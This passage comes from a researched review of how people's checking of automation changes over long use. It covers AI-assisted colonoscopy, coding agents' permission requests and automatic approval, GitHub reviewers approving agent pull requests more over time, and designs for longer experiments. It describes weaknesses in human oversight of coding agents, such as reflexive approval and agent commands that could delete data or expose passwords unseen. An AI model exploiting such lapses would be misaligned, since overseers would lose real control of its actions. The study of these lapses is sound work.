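| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
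| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |
| All | 226 of 795 (28.4%) | 145 of 648 (22.4%) | −6.0 |

Budzyń and colleagues think the fall was probably a harmful effect of AI on the doctors. They suggest that people who get used to AI help become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they decide without it. In support, they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI assistance.

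This resembles the result when Parasuraman's group switched off their engine-gauge automation: people used to constant reliability still found fewer faults than the others. But those participants had practised by hand for only minutes, while these doctors had done so for years. The doctors averaged about 39 AI-assisted examinations each in the analysed data, plus some that the researchers left out. So few examinations seem unlikely to have erased a skill built up over thousands. A change in attention or effort seems more plausible, and it might be easier to reverse.

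### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, so the centres could take more patients from the waiting list for diagnostic examinations. The number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. If the additional patients were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors had searched just as carefully.

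More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. After the researchers adjusted for sex and age, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower in the second period. But they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and they could not adjust for the reason for the examination in more than a third of patients because it was not recorded.

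The examinations with AI are a useful comparison because the same doctors performed them in the same months. The detection rate in them was 25.3 per cent, also below the 28.4 per cent that the doctors had achieved before they had any AI. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the rate by 8.1 points. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have searched less well themselves and the AI only partly made up for it. Either could explain why the rate was low both with and without AI, so the comparison is inconclusive.

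A less careful search should also find fewer adenomas in patients who have several. But among patients with at least one detected adenoma, the average number detected barely changed, from 1.91 before to 1.92 after. This fits a change in patients slightly better than a change in doctors, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a moderate fall.

Regression to the mean is another possible explanation. A centre with an unusually high rate in one period will probably have a lower one in the next, and rates did fall most at the two centres where they had been highest. This could explain why the fall was so uneven, but not why the overall rate fell, unless the centres had joined the study because their recent rates were high.

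The fall was uneven among the doctors too. The rate for the five women dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. There are too few doctors to conclude much about women and men, but the difference shows how much the overall result depends on a handful of people. As with the Volvo drivers, hundreds of observations do not make up for having few participants.

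The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel. Shorter inspections would have suggested that the doctors' behaviour had changed. A group of similar centres that had not introduced AI would have helped even more, because the suspension of screening would have affected them too. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order.

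Many trials of AI compare examinations with and without it by doctors who use it regularly. If regular use did lower these doctors' unaided rate, AI would look better in such trials than it would against doctors who had never used it. In Poland, the rate with AI was about three points higher than in unaided examinations in the same months, but about three points lower than before AI was introduced.

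By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on Okumura and colleagues' study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, calls the study's findings a reassuring signal. An aid that keeps pointing out what doctors miss could teach them to spot it, as long as they keep searching for themselves.

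## Reviewing coding agents over hundreds of sessions

Shah's students used a programming assistant for ten days. Many professional programmers have now worked for a year or more with coding agents, which carry out whole tasks instead of suggesting code. The companies that make these agents have records of far more use than any laboratory study covers.

### Where a person approves the work

A programmer gives a coding agent an instruction in ordinary language, such as to fix a bug. The agent then reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes or asks a question, or until the programmer stops it. The instruction and the work that follows make up one turn. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A typical session had about four turns, and each instruction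 led to an average of about ten actions. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it.

People can check a coding agent's work at two main points. During a turn, the agent may ask for permission before it acts. Afterwards, someone can review the code. On shared projects, the code usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that another programmer can approve, comment on or send back.

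Reviewing an agent's code does not replace checking its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) that a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. They surveyed 203 developers, of whom 105 carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of those 105, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without looking at it closely, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance.

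### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. At the time, the program required approval for each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

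The rise in automatic approval could mean that people check less as they get used to the agent, much as the Volvo drivers in Boston became more distracted. A user who turns on automatic approval no longer has to look at each action before it happens.

Anthropic favours another explanation, in which people change how they supervise. New users approve every step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and it advises against rules that would require people to approve every action. (It also sells the product that such rules would slow down.)

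The interruptions show that experienced users are watching at least some of the time, but not how many problems they miss. Suppose something goes wrong in 10 per cent of a new user's turns and she interrupts half of those, or 5 per cent of all turns. Later, she gives the agent harder work, and something goes wrong in 30 per cent of turns. If she now interrupts 9 per cent of all turns, her interruption rate has nearly doubled, but she catches only three problems in ten, down from five. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input.

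Some interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, people made 32 per cent of their interruptions to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. They made another 17 per cent because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14 per cent because they had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

Interruptions are also fairly rare. With four turns per session and a 9 per cent chance of interrupting each one, an experienced user would finish about two sessions in three without interrupting. The records don't show how often the agent needed stopping, so it is unclear whether users interrupt too rarely.

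The increase in automatic approval may not mean that individual users changed. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was an unusually heavy user, averaging about five a day. Suppose 20 of every 100 new users approve everything automatically from the start and the other 80 never do. If 10 of the first group and 15 of the second reach 750 sessions, the share using automatic approval rises from 20 to 40 per cent without anyone changing their habits. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would rule this out.

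Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because they had less to correct.

### Objections after the agent has finished

Counting interruptions also misses the objections people make after a turn ends. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns and objected after another 46 per cent, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Interruptions were therefore less than a tenth of all objections.

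Baumann and colleagues found that the interruption rate stayed stable over the months of their study. This does not contradict Anthropic's finding, because their study tracked the rate by calendar date rather than by each user's experience. New users joining throughout the study could have hidden a rise among users who stayed.

Users who let the agent write virtually all the code objected about as often as those who wrote part of it themselves, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Their objections do not show that they read the code, however, because a user can report that a program crashes without reading any of it. These users kept 65 per cent of the lines the agent wrote, compared with 56 per cent among those who shared the writing with the agent. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent may have produced more suitable code in those sessions, or the users may have examined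 it less.

### Getting used to permission requests

Permission requests could easily lead to habituation, where people pay less attention to each new request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex. Users may also be right to approve nearly all of them, since most requests are probably routine. Plans give people more to disagree about, because a safe plan can still be the wrong way to build something.

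In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. However, 69 per cent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped the agent when necessary. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people had become careless than admitted it.

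Their interviews show that people can repeatedly approve requests for different reasons, which a log of approvals would not distinguish. Some paid less attention because the agent was working in an isolated environment where it could do little damage, which is a good reason to check less. Others faced so many requests that they could not read them all.

People may also overestimate how harmless their past approvals were. If an agent exposes a password and nobody misuses it for months, the person who approved the action will remember it as another harmless request.

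Attention can also fall within a single session. In a test Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped about 17 per cent of harmful requests early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This drop could reflect habituation, the vigilance decrement or both.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy took more precautions elsewhere. These developers tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. This counts somewhat against Anthropic's explanation that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with other kinds of oversight. But the survey asked people only once, so it can't show whether anyone's oversight had changed, and 57 per cent of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

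In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed the same 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and six months later. Most felt they spent less time on most programming tasks, especially writing code, and the balance of their work shifted modestly towards verification. Engineers can spend a larger share of the day on checking and still check each change less. If a programmer spends twice as long on review but the agent triples the amount of code, she spends a third less time on each line.

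Usage records will also be harder to compare because, on 14 August 2026, Anthropic stopped making step-by-step approval the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A new user who has automatic approval from the first day may not have learned to trust the agent.

### Four hundred reviewers on GitHub

Pull requests offer a longer record of individual people's decisions. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses public data from GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents between January and July 2025.

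The study put each reviewer's reviews in order, divided them into tenths, and then combined all the first tenths, all the second tenths, and so on.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

(An inline comment is one attached to a particular line of code. Reviewers can also comment on a pull request without approving it or asking for changes, so the first two rows don't add up to 100 per cent.)

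The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first tenth and the last. When Yu and colleagues instead compared the earlier and later parts of each person's record, the rate rose by 6.7 points, from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. The second estimate is smaller mainly because it averages over the gradual rise. The two estimates largely reflect the same trend, since the rate averaged 29.3 per cent over the first five tenths and 36.7 per cent over the last five. The 6.7-point figure is the better guide to how much reviewers changed over the whole period.

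People who did more reviews count for more in both figures. If every reviewer counts equally, the rise is 6.1 points, with a rough 95 per cent interval from 3.6 to 8.6, so the average change is probably real, though modest.

It is much harder to tell which reviewers changed. Yu and colleagues report that 52 per cent became more approving, 28 per cent became less approving and the rest stayed the same. But half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer. For someone with 17 reviews and a constant one-in-three chance of approving each, the difference in approval rate between the first and second halves of their reviews would have a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points by chance. The actual standard deviation across reviewers was 25 points, so many of those who seemed to become stricter may not have changed.

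The typical reviewer also had little exposure, completing only 17 reviews in the seven-month study. That is closer to the 20 diagnoses in Manzey's spacecraft experiment than to the 750 sessions in Anthropic's records.

### Time, size and human-written code

Approval could have risen because of changes on GitHub in 2025 unrelated to reviewers' individual experience. To test this, Yu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each reviewer's decisions, with the number of reviews so far and the calendar date as separate predictors. More experience was associated with more approval for 65 per cent of reviewers, and a later date for 46 per cent, which is about what one would expect if date made no consistent difference.

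This is useful but fairly weak evidence. For any one person, experience and date both only increase, so the model can separate their effects only if that person reviews at an uneven pace. About 17 reviews per person is little data for this. The researchers also compare an average coefficient of 0.11 for experience with one of −0.007 for date. If the first is per review and the second per day, as their description suggests, the sizes aren't comparable. An effect of −0.007 a day would halve the odds of approval in 100 days.

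The median number of changed lines per pull request stayed about the same over the seven months, which rules out the simple explanation that the agents were submitting smaller changes that were easier to approve. The changes could still have become easier to understand or better written.

A third check used 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 31 per cent of the agents' work and 38 per cent of the human work. By June, approval of the agents' work had risen and approval of human work had fallen, so the agents' approval rate was about 10 points higher. Reviewers were therefore not just becoming more lenient in general.

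This comparison covers groups of reviewers month by month, because only 26 people had enough data to compare within each person. It also can't show why the agents' work did better. Reviewers might have become less careful with agents' work in particular, the agents might have improved, or programmers might have started giving them tasks that suited them. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025.

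The figures omit people who did not review at all, so a busy reviewer who stops looking at agents' code altogether keeps the same approval rate. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a 2026 paper on AI-written pull requests, cites research by Duma and colleagues in which many such requests received no review. It also cites a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Reviewers may therefore check AI-generated code less than they used to and still spend more effort on it than on human work.

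### Better code or less careful review

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approval. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code deserved more trust, had too much work, or become habituated and started approving by reflex. The researchers favour habituation combined with a growing workload, mainly because reviewers made fewer comments as they approved more.

However, the fall in comments is partly to be expected from the rise in approvals, because a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to criticise. Suppose approvals never include inline comments and every other review includes 1.4 on average, from the first tenth to the last. The rise in approval from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent would then reduce the average from 1.01 comments to 0.81, almost exactly the observed fall. This exaggerates the effect, since approvals sometimes include comments, but the fall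 in comments is not independent evidence that reviewers looked less carefully. For the same reason, it is unsurprising that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments.

The time between the opening of a pull request and its review doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the code either. The median rose from 3.9 hours in reviewers' earlier records to 13.5 hours in their later ones, but nearly all of that could be time when nobody was looking at the code. A reviewer with a long queue might leave a request overnight, then either approve it in seconds or read it carefully.

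Distinguishing habituation from justified trust requires knowing how good the code was. The invented numbers below show how either could produce roughly the observed rise in approval.

| | Good changes per 100 | Good changes approved | Bad changes approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reviews | 30 | 27 | 1 | 28 |
| Later, if the code improves | 45 | 41 | 1 | 42 |
| Later, if reviewers become careless | 30 | 28 | 14 | 42 |

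Reviewers could leave fewer comments either because the code has improved and gives careful reviewers less to criticise, or because reviewers have become careless and overlook more. If the code has improved, only one of the 42 approved changes is bad, compared with a third of them if reviewers have become careless.

Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, for example by counting the defects found after the code went into use. They acknowledge that higher approval would be rational if the agents improved. It may also be that the agents improved but reviewers relaxed more than the improvement justified.

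### How reviewers' comments changed

If reviewers were becoming careless, their remaining comments might become vaguer or more repetitive. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) looked for this in 10,104 comments by the same reviewers in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether they contained a question or a request for a change. None of the four measures declined consistently with experience.

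Comments also stayed the same length, at about 17.6 words each in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. Reviewers wrote fewer of them, which is consistent with the fall in words per review in the earlier paper. One comment per review at 17.6 words gives about 18 words, and 0.79 comments at 17.5 words gives about 14, close to that paper's figures.

When reviewers did comment, they seem to have put as much effort into their comments as before. They may have remained careful but found less to criticise, or they may have approved some changes without reading them and examined the rest as usual, so this is only weak evidence against habituation.

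Yu and colleagues had also expected changes in language to come before changes in approval and so serve as an early warning. Instead, changes in approval predicted later changes in how often comments referred to specific code, and evidence for the opposite order was weak.

Another method did detect a change in individual reviewers. The researchers used a language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the average for each reviewer's earlier comments with the average for their later ones. The two averages were further apart than when the researchers shuffled that reviewer's comments into a random order. The change didn't show up in the group averages because reviewers changed in different directions.

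The method detects changes in a person's comments over time, which the paper presents as a way to detect habituation. But a reviewer's comments would also change if they moved from discussing a website's layout to discussing its database, even if they were just as careful.

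## What short and long studies can each establish

The GitHub reviewers typically completed 17 reviews of agents' code in seven months, while the people watching engine gauges faced 192 faults in two hours. Which group had more exposure depends on the definition, because researchers use the word for at least four quantities: minutes within a session, number of uses, failures or limits encountered, and gaps between sessions.

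People tire during long sessions, learn about the automation from trouble-free uses and failures, and have time between sessions to recover and to forget.

Two studies of adaptive cruise control show how much the choice matters. Mbelekani and Yang (2023), in *Long-term behavioural adaptation and learning curve of humans interacting with AVs*, describe a month-long trial by Weinberger and colleagues in which most drivers said they had become comfortable with the system after about two weeks, or 2,800 km. The trust of Beggiato and colleagues' drivers levelled off at about the fifth drive. That was after only 185 km, but nearly a month into the study if they spaced their drives evenly. By distance, Beggiato's drivers settled 15 times sooner, and by the calendar they settled later. (Comfort and trust are not quite the same thing, which may explain part of the difference.)

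The table puts the main cases side by side.

| Setting | Use per person | Failures or limits met | Outcome | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic aid | One 2-hour session | 2 failures | Time to find what the aid missed | Slower than unaided group at first failure, similar at second |
| Engine gauges | 2 hours in four sessions, the last 20 minutes without automation | 20 to 70 failures | Share of failures caught | Lower with constant than with variable reliability after about 20 minutes |
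| Highly reliable cockpit displays | Three sessions | 1 failure | Quality of monitoring | Fell with experience |
| Spacecraft diagnoses | 30 minutes or 2 hours | 1 or 2 wrong diagnoses | Necessary checks made | Steady over two hours, higher after an early failure |
| Cruise control on real roads | 7 hours in ten drives | None staged | Trust | Rose, then levelled off |
| Simulated city, Munich | 2 hours in five drives | 1 failure, and either no limits or about 25 | Total time looking away | No significant change, with a gaze monitor |
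| Simulated commute, Nottingham | 100 minutes in five days | 1 urgent takeover | Watching the road; steering after takeover | Watching fell, steering improved |
| Volvo trials | 16 minutes to 3 hours in four weeks | None staged | Share of time distracted | Rose in two groups, steady in the third |
| Tesla trial | About 870 miles in four weeks | None staged | Hands off the wheel around alerts | Rose |
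| House hunting | Up to 6 suggestions in three sessions | 0 to 6 wrong suggestions | Acceptance of suggestions | Rose with right advice, fell when advice turned wrong |
| Programming students | Ten-day project | Not counted | Trust | Rose for 39%, fell for 37% |
| Colonoscopy | About 39 aided examinations in three months | Not recorded | Detection rate without AI | Fell by 6 points |
| Claude Code | Up to 750 sessions or more | Not recorded | Full automatic approval | More common among experienced users |
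| Agents' pull requests | Typically 17 reviews in seven months | Not recorded | Approval rate | Rose by 6.7 points |

Researchers knew exactly how often the automation had failed only in studies where people used it for a few hours at most. They did not record its failures in the studies where people used it for weeks or months. The field therefore has almost no data on how people respond to a known failure after long use, which is what worries most people about automation.

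The studies also measure outcomes that are too different to infer a trend by comparing them by duration. Trust, glances, approvals and detection rates could each change differently over time in the same person.

### The case for short experiments

Thackray and Touchstone randomly assigned students to work with or without the aid, and used two different sets of missed aircraft so that one unusually hard pair could not determine the result. This design left few possible explanations for why the aided students found the first missed pair more slowly, while a usage log usually leaves more.

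Short experiments also let researchers remove one suspected cause at a time. Parasuraman and colleagues could take away the steering and fuel tasks to see whether the complacency disappeared, but researchers could not relieve pilots of steering for a month-long study.

A positive result from a short experiment can show that an effect doesn't require long exposure. For example, if people miss more failures after 20 minutes, complacency doesn't take months to form. A negative result is much weaker evidence about long use, because an effect that hasn't appeared in two hours may still appear in two months.

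An effect found in one session can shrink with repeated use, though. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a language model for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the model tailored its replies using a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. After the first day, this group was less inclined to take the advice than people whose model had no information about them. The researchers estimated that this gap, initially 0.39 scale points, had roughly halved by the fifth day. A single-session study would have found the larger gap but could not have shown that it shrank.

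That trial also shows that long studies can use random assignment. Researchers can randomise people for five days or a year if they can afford it, but controlling everything else for that long is much harder.

### The case for long studies

People develop habits that an experimenter might not think to test, such as the Tesla drivers' ways of silencing alerts. Researchers could study these in a laboratory in an afternoon, but only after someone had seen drivers use them.

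Long studies of real products also reproduce the real failure rate without researchers having to know what it is. The road trials used ordinary cars, so failures were as rare as they are in everyday driving.

Some outcomes also take too long to appear in a single session, such as a doctor's loss of skill after three months of disuse. Even changes that begin in the first session may be too small to detect at that point. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people felt closer to the model and rated it as more competent and useful as the days passed, whether or not it tailored its replies. The researchers measured an average change of 0.12 to 0.19 standard deviations per session. A single-session study can't measure change between sessions, however many people take part.

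### Threats to long studies

In the relationship-advice trial, 1,107 people finished the first session and 999 finished all five, a loss of 9.75 per cent. The three groups lost people at similar rates, which is reassuring, although different kinds of people could still have left each group. The researchers analysed only people who completed every session, so unenthusiastic participants leaving halfway through can't explain the growing closeness. But closeness may grow only among people willing to come back every day.

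People choose whether to keep using a product and when to turn it on. The programmers with 750 sessions were unusually keen, and the Volvo drivers may have saved Pilot Assist for easy stretches of road. Researchers can remove this self-selection bias by randomising who gets access and comparing everyone who had it with everyone who didn't, but including people who had access and never used the system makes the measured effect smaller. If only half of the people with access use the system, and using it increases the share of time they are distracted by 10 percentage points, the groups will differ by 5 points.

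Software updates and outside events can affect results during a study. The Teslas in one trial ran 12 software versions, and Poland suspended its screening programme in the middle of the colonoscopy study. Following a comparison group over the same dates helps account for events that affect everyone, but the group must differ in the exposure being studied. All three of Akbulut's groups talked to an AI, and by the end two were less comfortable asking other people for advice. Without a group that used no AI, we can't tell whether the chatbot caused this or whether, for example, five days of thinking about difficult relationships did.

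If the automation is updated during a long study, comparisons between groups remain fair as long as every group receives the update at once, but researchers can't tell which version people had got used to. Freezing the software avoids this problem, but the study then tests a version that is no longer in use.

People behave better when they know someone is filming them. If they gradually forget the camera, their behaviour will get worse over the weeks, which looks just like growing complacency. This may be why the Utah commuters used their phones more each week even on days without automation. Observation also affects behaviour in short studies, but it changes the overall level more than the trend.

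Nobody recorded which approved changes in the GitHub data were bad, but researchers could have experts re-examine a random sample. If 5 per cent of approved changes are bad, a sample of 200 would estimate that share to within about 3 percentage points. Auditing early and late reviews separately would help to distinguish better code from less careful review, though detecting a small change would require a larger sample.

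### A first failure in session 1, 5 or 20

A single study could combine staged failures with weeks of use. Pradhan did part of this in *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality*, which brought drivers back for four simulator sessions about a week apart and randomly assigned them to meet either routine situations or a mixture of routine and rare ones. Both groups had the same number of sessions at the same intervals, so only the events differed. The next step is to vary how much error-free use people have before they all face the same event.

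Suppose researchers run 22 half-hour sessions in a simulated control room, five a week. An automated aid diagnoses faults while participants also do other tasks. The researchers randomly assign participants to four groups. In three groups, the aid makes a single mistake, ten minutes into session 1 for one group, session 5 for another and session 20 for the third. The fourth group works without the aid and diagnoses the same fault by hand in all three sessions. To stop this group from recognising the fault, the researchers prepare three equally difficult versions and rotate them across sessions and groups.

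Participants don't know when the failure will come. The study continues past session 20 because people may expect a surprise in a final session. At the end of a session with a failure, the researchers tell anyone who missed it. Otherwise, some people in the early-failure group would keep believing that the aid was perfect.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Misses at a first failure in session 20 and in session 1 | 19 more sessions, including error-free use, practice and the passage of time |
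| The same difference, minus the change in the manual group | Working with a reliable aid instead of by hand |
| Checking in session 19, after a failure in session 1 and before any failure | Having met one failure, with equal use |
| Checking in session 19, after a failure in session 1 and in session 5 | When the failure came, and how long ago |

The failure always comes after ten minutes, so the vigilance decrement can't explain a difference between sessions. The researchers could also study fatigue by moving the failure to minute 25 for half of each group, and gaps between sessions by having half of the participants come once a week. Each addition doubles the number of groups, which is one reason to run the basic version first.

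In the second comparison, the manual group spends weeks practising diagnosis, while the aided groups mostly watch the aid do it. If the aided groups miss the failure more often, they may have stopped checking or become worse at diagnosis. Switching the aid off in session 22 would help to distinguish these explanations, because everyone would then have to look for faults.

Even this design gives people only ten hours of use before the last failure. Researchers would learn much more from it about the first weeks with a new system than from a two-hour session, but still little about the tenth year.

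### A separate curve for each person

The failure itself gives one hit or miss per person, but the researchers can measure checking in every session. Mbelekani and Yang give the power law of learning as a + bN^(−c), where N is the number of trials. A version for this experiment, with its own curve for each person, is

C(s) = a + b × s^(−c) + d × F(s) + error

C(s) is the percentage of necessary checks that a person makes in session s. Her checking starts b percentage points above the level a and falls toward it, and c sets how quickly it falls. F(s) is 0 until she has experienced the failure and 1 in later sessions, so d is how much the failure changes her checking.

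Take someone with a = 60, b = 35 and c = 0.5. She makes 95 per cent of the checks in session 1, about 76 per cent in session 5 and 68 per cent in session 20. If d is 20, a failure in session 5 would put her back at about 94 per cent in session 6. (This version assumes that the effect of a failure lasts. A further term could let it fade.)

Each person has her own a, b and d. The researchers would fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates the average curve and how widely people vary around it. For someone with few or erratic sessions, the model pulls the estimate towards the average. Standard software can fit the model if the researchers hold c fixed, and they can try a range of values for c and keep the one that fits best. Akbulut and colleagues used a simpler model of the same family, with straight lines instead of curves. Straight lines are reasonable for five sessions but would predict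 that change continues indefinitely.

Fitting a separate curve to each person matters because the average may not describe any of them. If four people check everything until they stop completely, after sessions 2, 6, 11 and 17 respectively, average checking falls from 100 per cent to 75, 50, 25 and then 0. The average makes it look as if people slowly relax over several weeks, but each person stopped from one session to the next. A power curve would also fit each of these records badly, so researchers should plot individual records before trusting any model.

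### How many people it would take

Suppose 20 per cent of people miss the failure in session 1 and 35 per cent miss it in session 20. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.15² ≈ 135

Subtracting the change in the manual group adds uncertainty. If that group misses 15 per cent both times, and we treat its two results as independent, the number rises to about 224 per group.

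If participants dropped out at the same rate per session as in Akbulut's trial, 39 per cent would be gone by session 20, so the researchers would have to start with about 365 people in each group, or 1,460 in all. At the $20 an hour that Akbulut and colleagues paid, 11 hours per person would cost up to about $320,000, excluding the cost of building the simulator and analysing the data.

Recruiting more people makes up for the numbers lost to dropout, but those who stay may still differ from those who left. Suppose 35 per cent of those who remain in session 20 miss the failure. The rate for the whole group would have been 21 per cent if everyone who left would have caught it, and 60 per cent if they would all have missed it. The true rate is probably much closer to 35 per cent, but spending money on persuading people to stay may be more useful than spending it on recruiting. Researchers could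 also compare those who remain with the members of the session-1 group who stayed equally long, although this works only if an early failure doesn't itself drive people away.

Finding when the change levels off would require far more people. If misses follow the power law with c at 0.5 and rise by 15 points by session 20, nearly 11 of those points come by session 5. Detecting the remaining 4 points between sessions 5 and 20 would require about 1,850 people in each group. The repeated measurements of checking are better for looking for a plateau because each person contributes up to 19 sessions before the failure.

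These formulas are only a starting point. Akbulut and colleagues instead simulated their trial 5,000 times and found that they needed 380 people per group to have at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, after correcting for testing several outcomes. They ended up with about 331 per group. A simulation of the staggered design could include dropout, individual curves and the correlation between sessions from the same person.

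### Reliance today and skill months later

In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, Sander de Jong argues that measures taken right after people use an AI can't show whether they will be able to reason without it months later. A longer study can also miss this if it doesn't measure people's own ability. De Jong adds that even studies that follow trust over repeated use mostly examine whether people rely on the AI appropriately, not what happens to that ability.

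Two people can rely on an AI equally well and still differ greatly in skill. For example, two trainee doctors who accept every correct diagnosis from an AI and reject every wrong one both have perfect reliance scores. One might work out her own answer before looking at the AI's, while the other looks at the AI's answer first and only checks whether it fits. They may perform very differently when the AI is down, because the first has practiced diagnosing and the second has practiced checking.

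De Jong cites two findings that point in this direction. Fernandes and colleagues found that people did better on a task with a language model but became overconfident about how well they had done. Goh and colleagues found that access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone outperformed them. These findings show that good results with an AI, or access to a good AI, need not mean better human judgement, but they do not show that anyone lost a skill.

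The argument also applies to remedies for over-reliance. Some systems withhold the AI's suggestion until users have thought about the problem, or ask them questions about it. These methods have reduced over-reliance within single sessions. Over months, people may learn to click through the questions, as the Tesla drivers learned to satisfy the wheel sensor. De Jong also raises the possibility that the prompts keep working but people come to think critically only when prompted. A test of lasting skill would therefore have to remove the prompts as well as the AI.

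The staggered design could include such a test. Everyone would diagnose faults by hand before the first session, in session 22 and again three months later. The manual group is essential for detecting learning that the aided groups missed. If the manual group improves from 70 to 80 per cent correct while the aided groups stay at 70, the aided groups have lost no skill but have missed ten percentage points of improvement. Without the manual group, a before-and-after comparison would show no effect.

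Immediate measures can help answer questions about skill. If people accept answers in two seconds without attempting the problem, they are clearly getting little practice, and it is reasonable to worry. But this doesn't establish how much skill they lose or how quickly they could regain it. De Jong leaves open how much evidence an organisation should want before it adopts or rejects these methods, and the answer surely depends on what happens when the AI is unavailable.

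### What an hour can answer

A one-hour study can show whether people notice a staged failure more often with one display than with another, whether a competing task makes them miss it, and whether telling them about a system's limits reduces the trust they lose when it reaches one of those limits. It can also show whether 20 minutes of faultless operation makes people check the system less. In each case, the researcher compares groups whose experience she controls, and the results apply to people who are new to the system.

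Two or three sessions are enough to test whether a change persists after a night's sleep. Bailey needed only three to detect a decline in monitoring. Adding sessions is an easy improvement on a single-session study, and many laboratories could do it without changing anything else.

A one-hour study can't show how often people will eventually check a system's work, what they do with the system when nobody has asked them to use it, or how well they can work without it after a year. It also can't show how they react to the first failure after 1,000 good uses, unless the task is short enough to complete 1,000 times in an hour. Mbelekani and Yang still treat "How long is long enough?" as an open question. The answer depends on what is being studied, since trust in cruise control may settle in an afternoon's driving, while a surgeon's unaided skill may take years to change.
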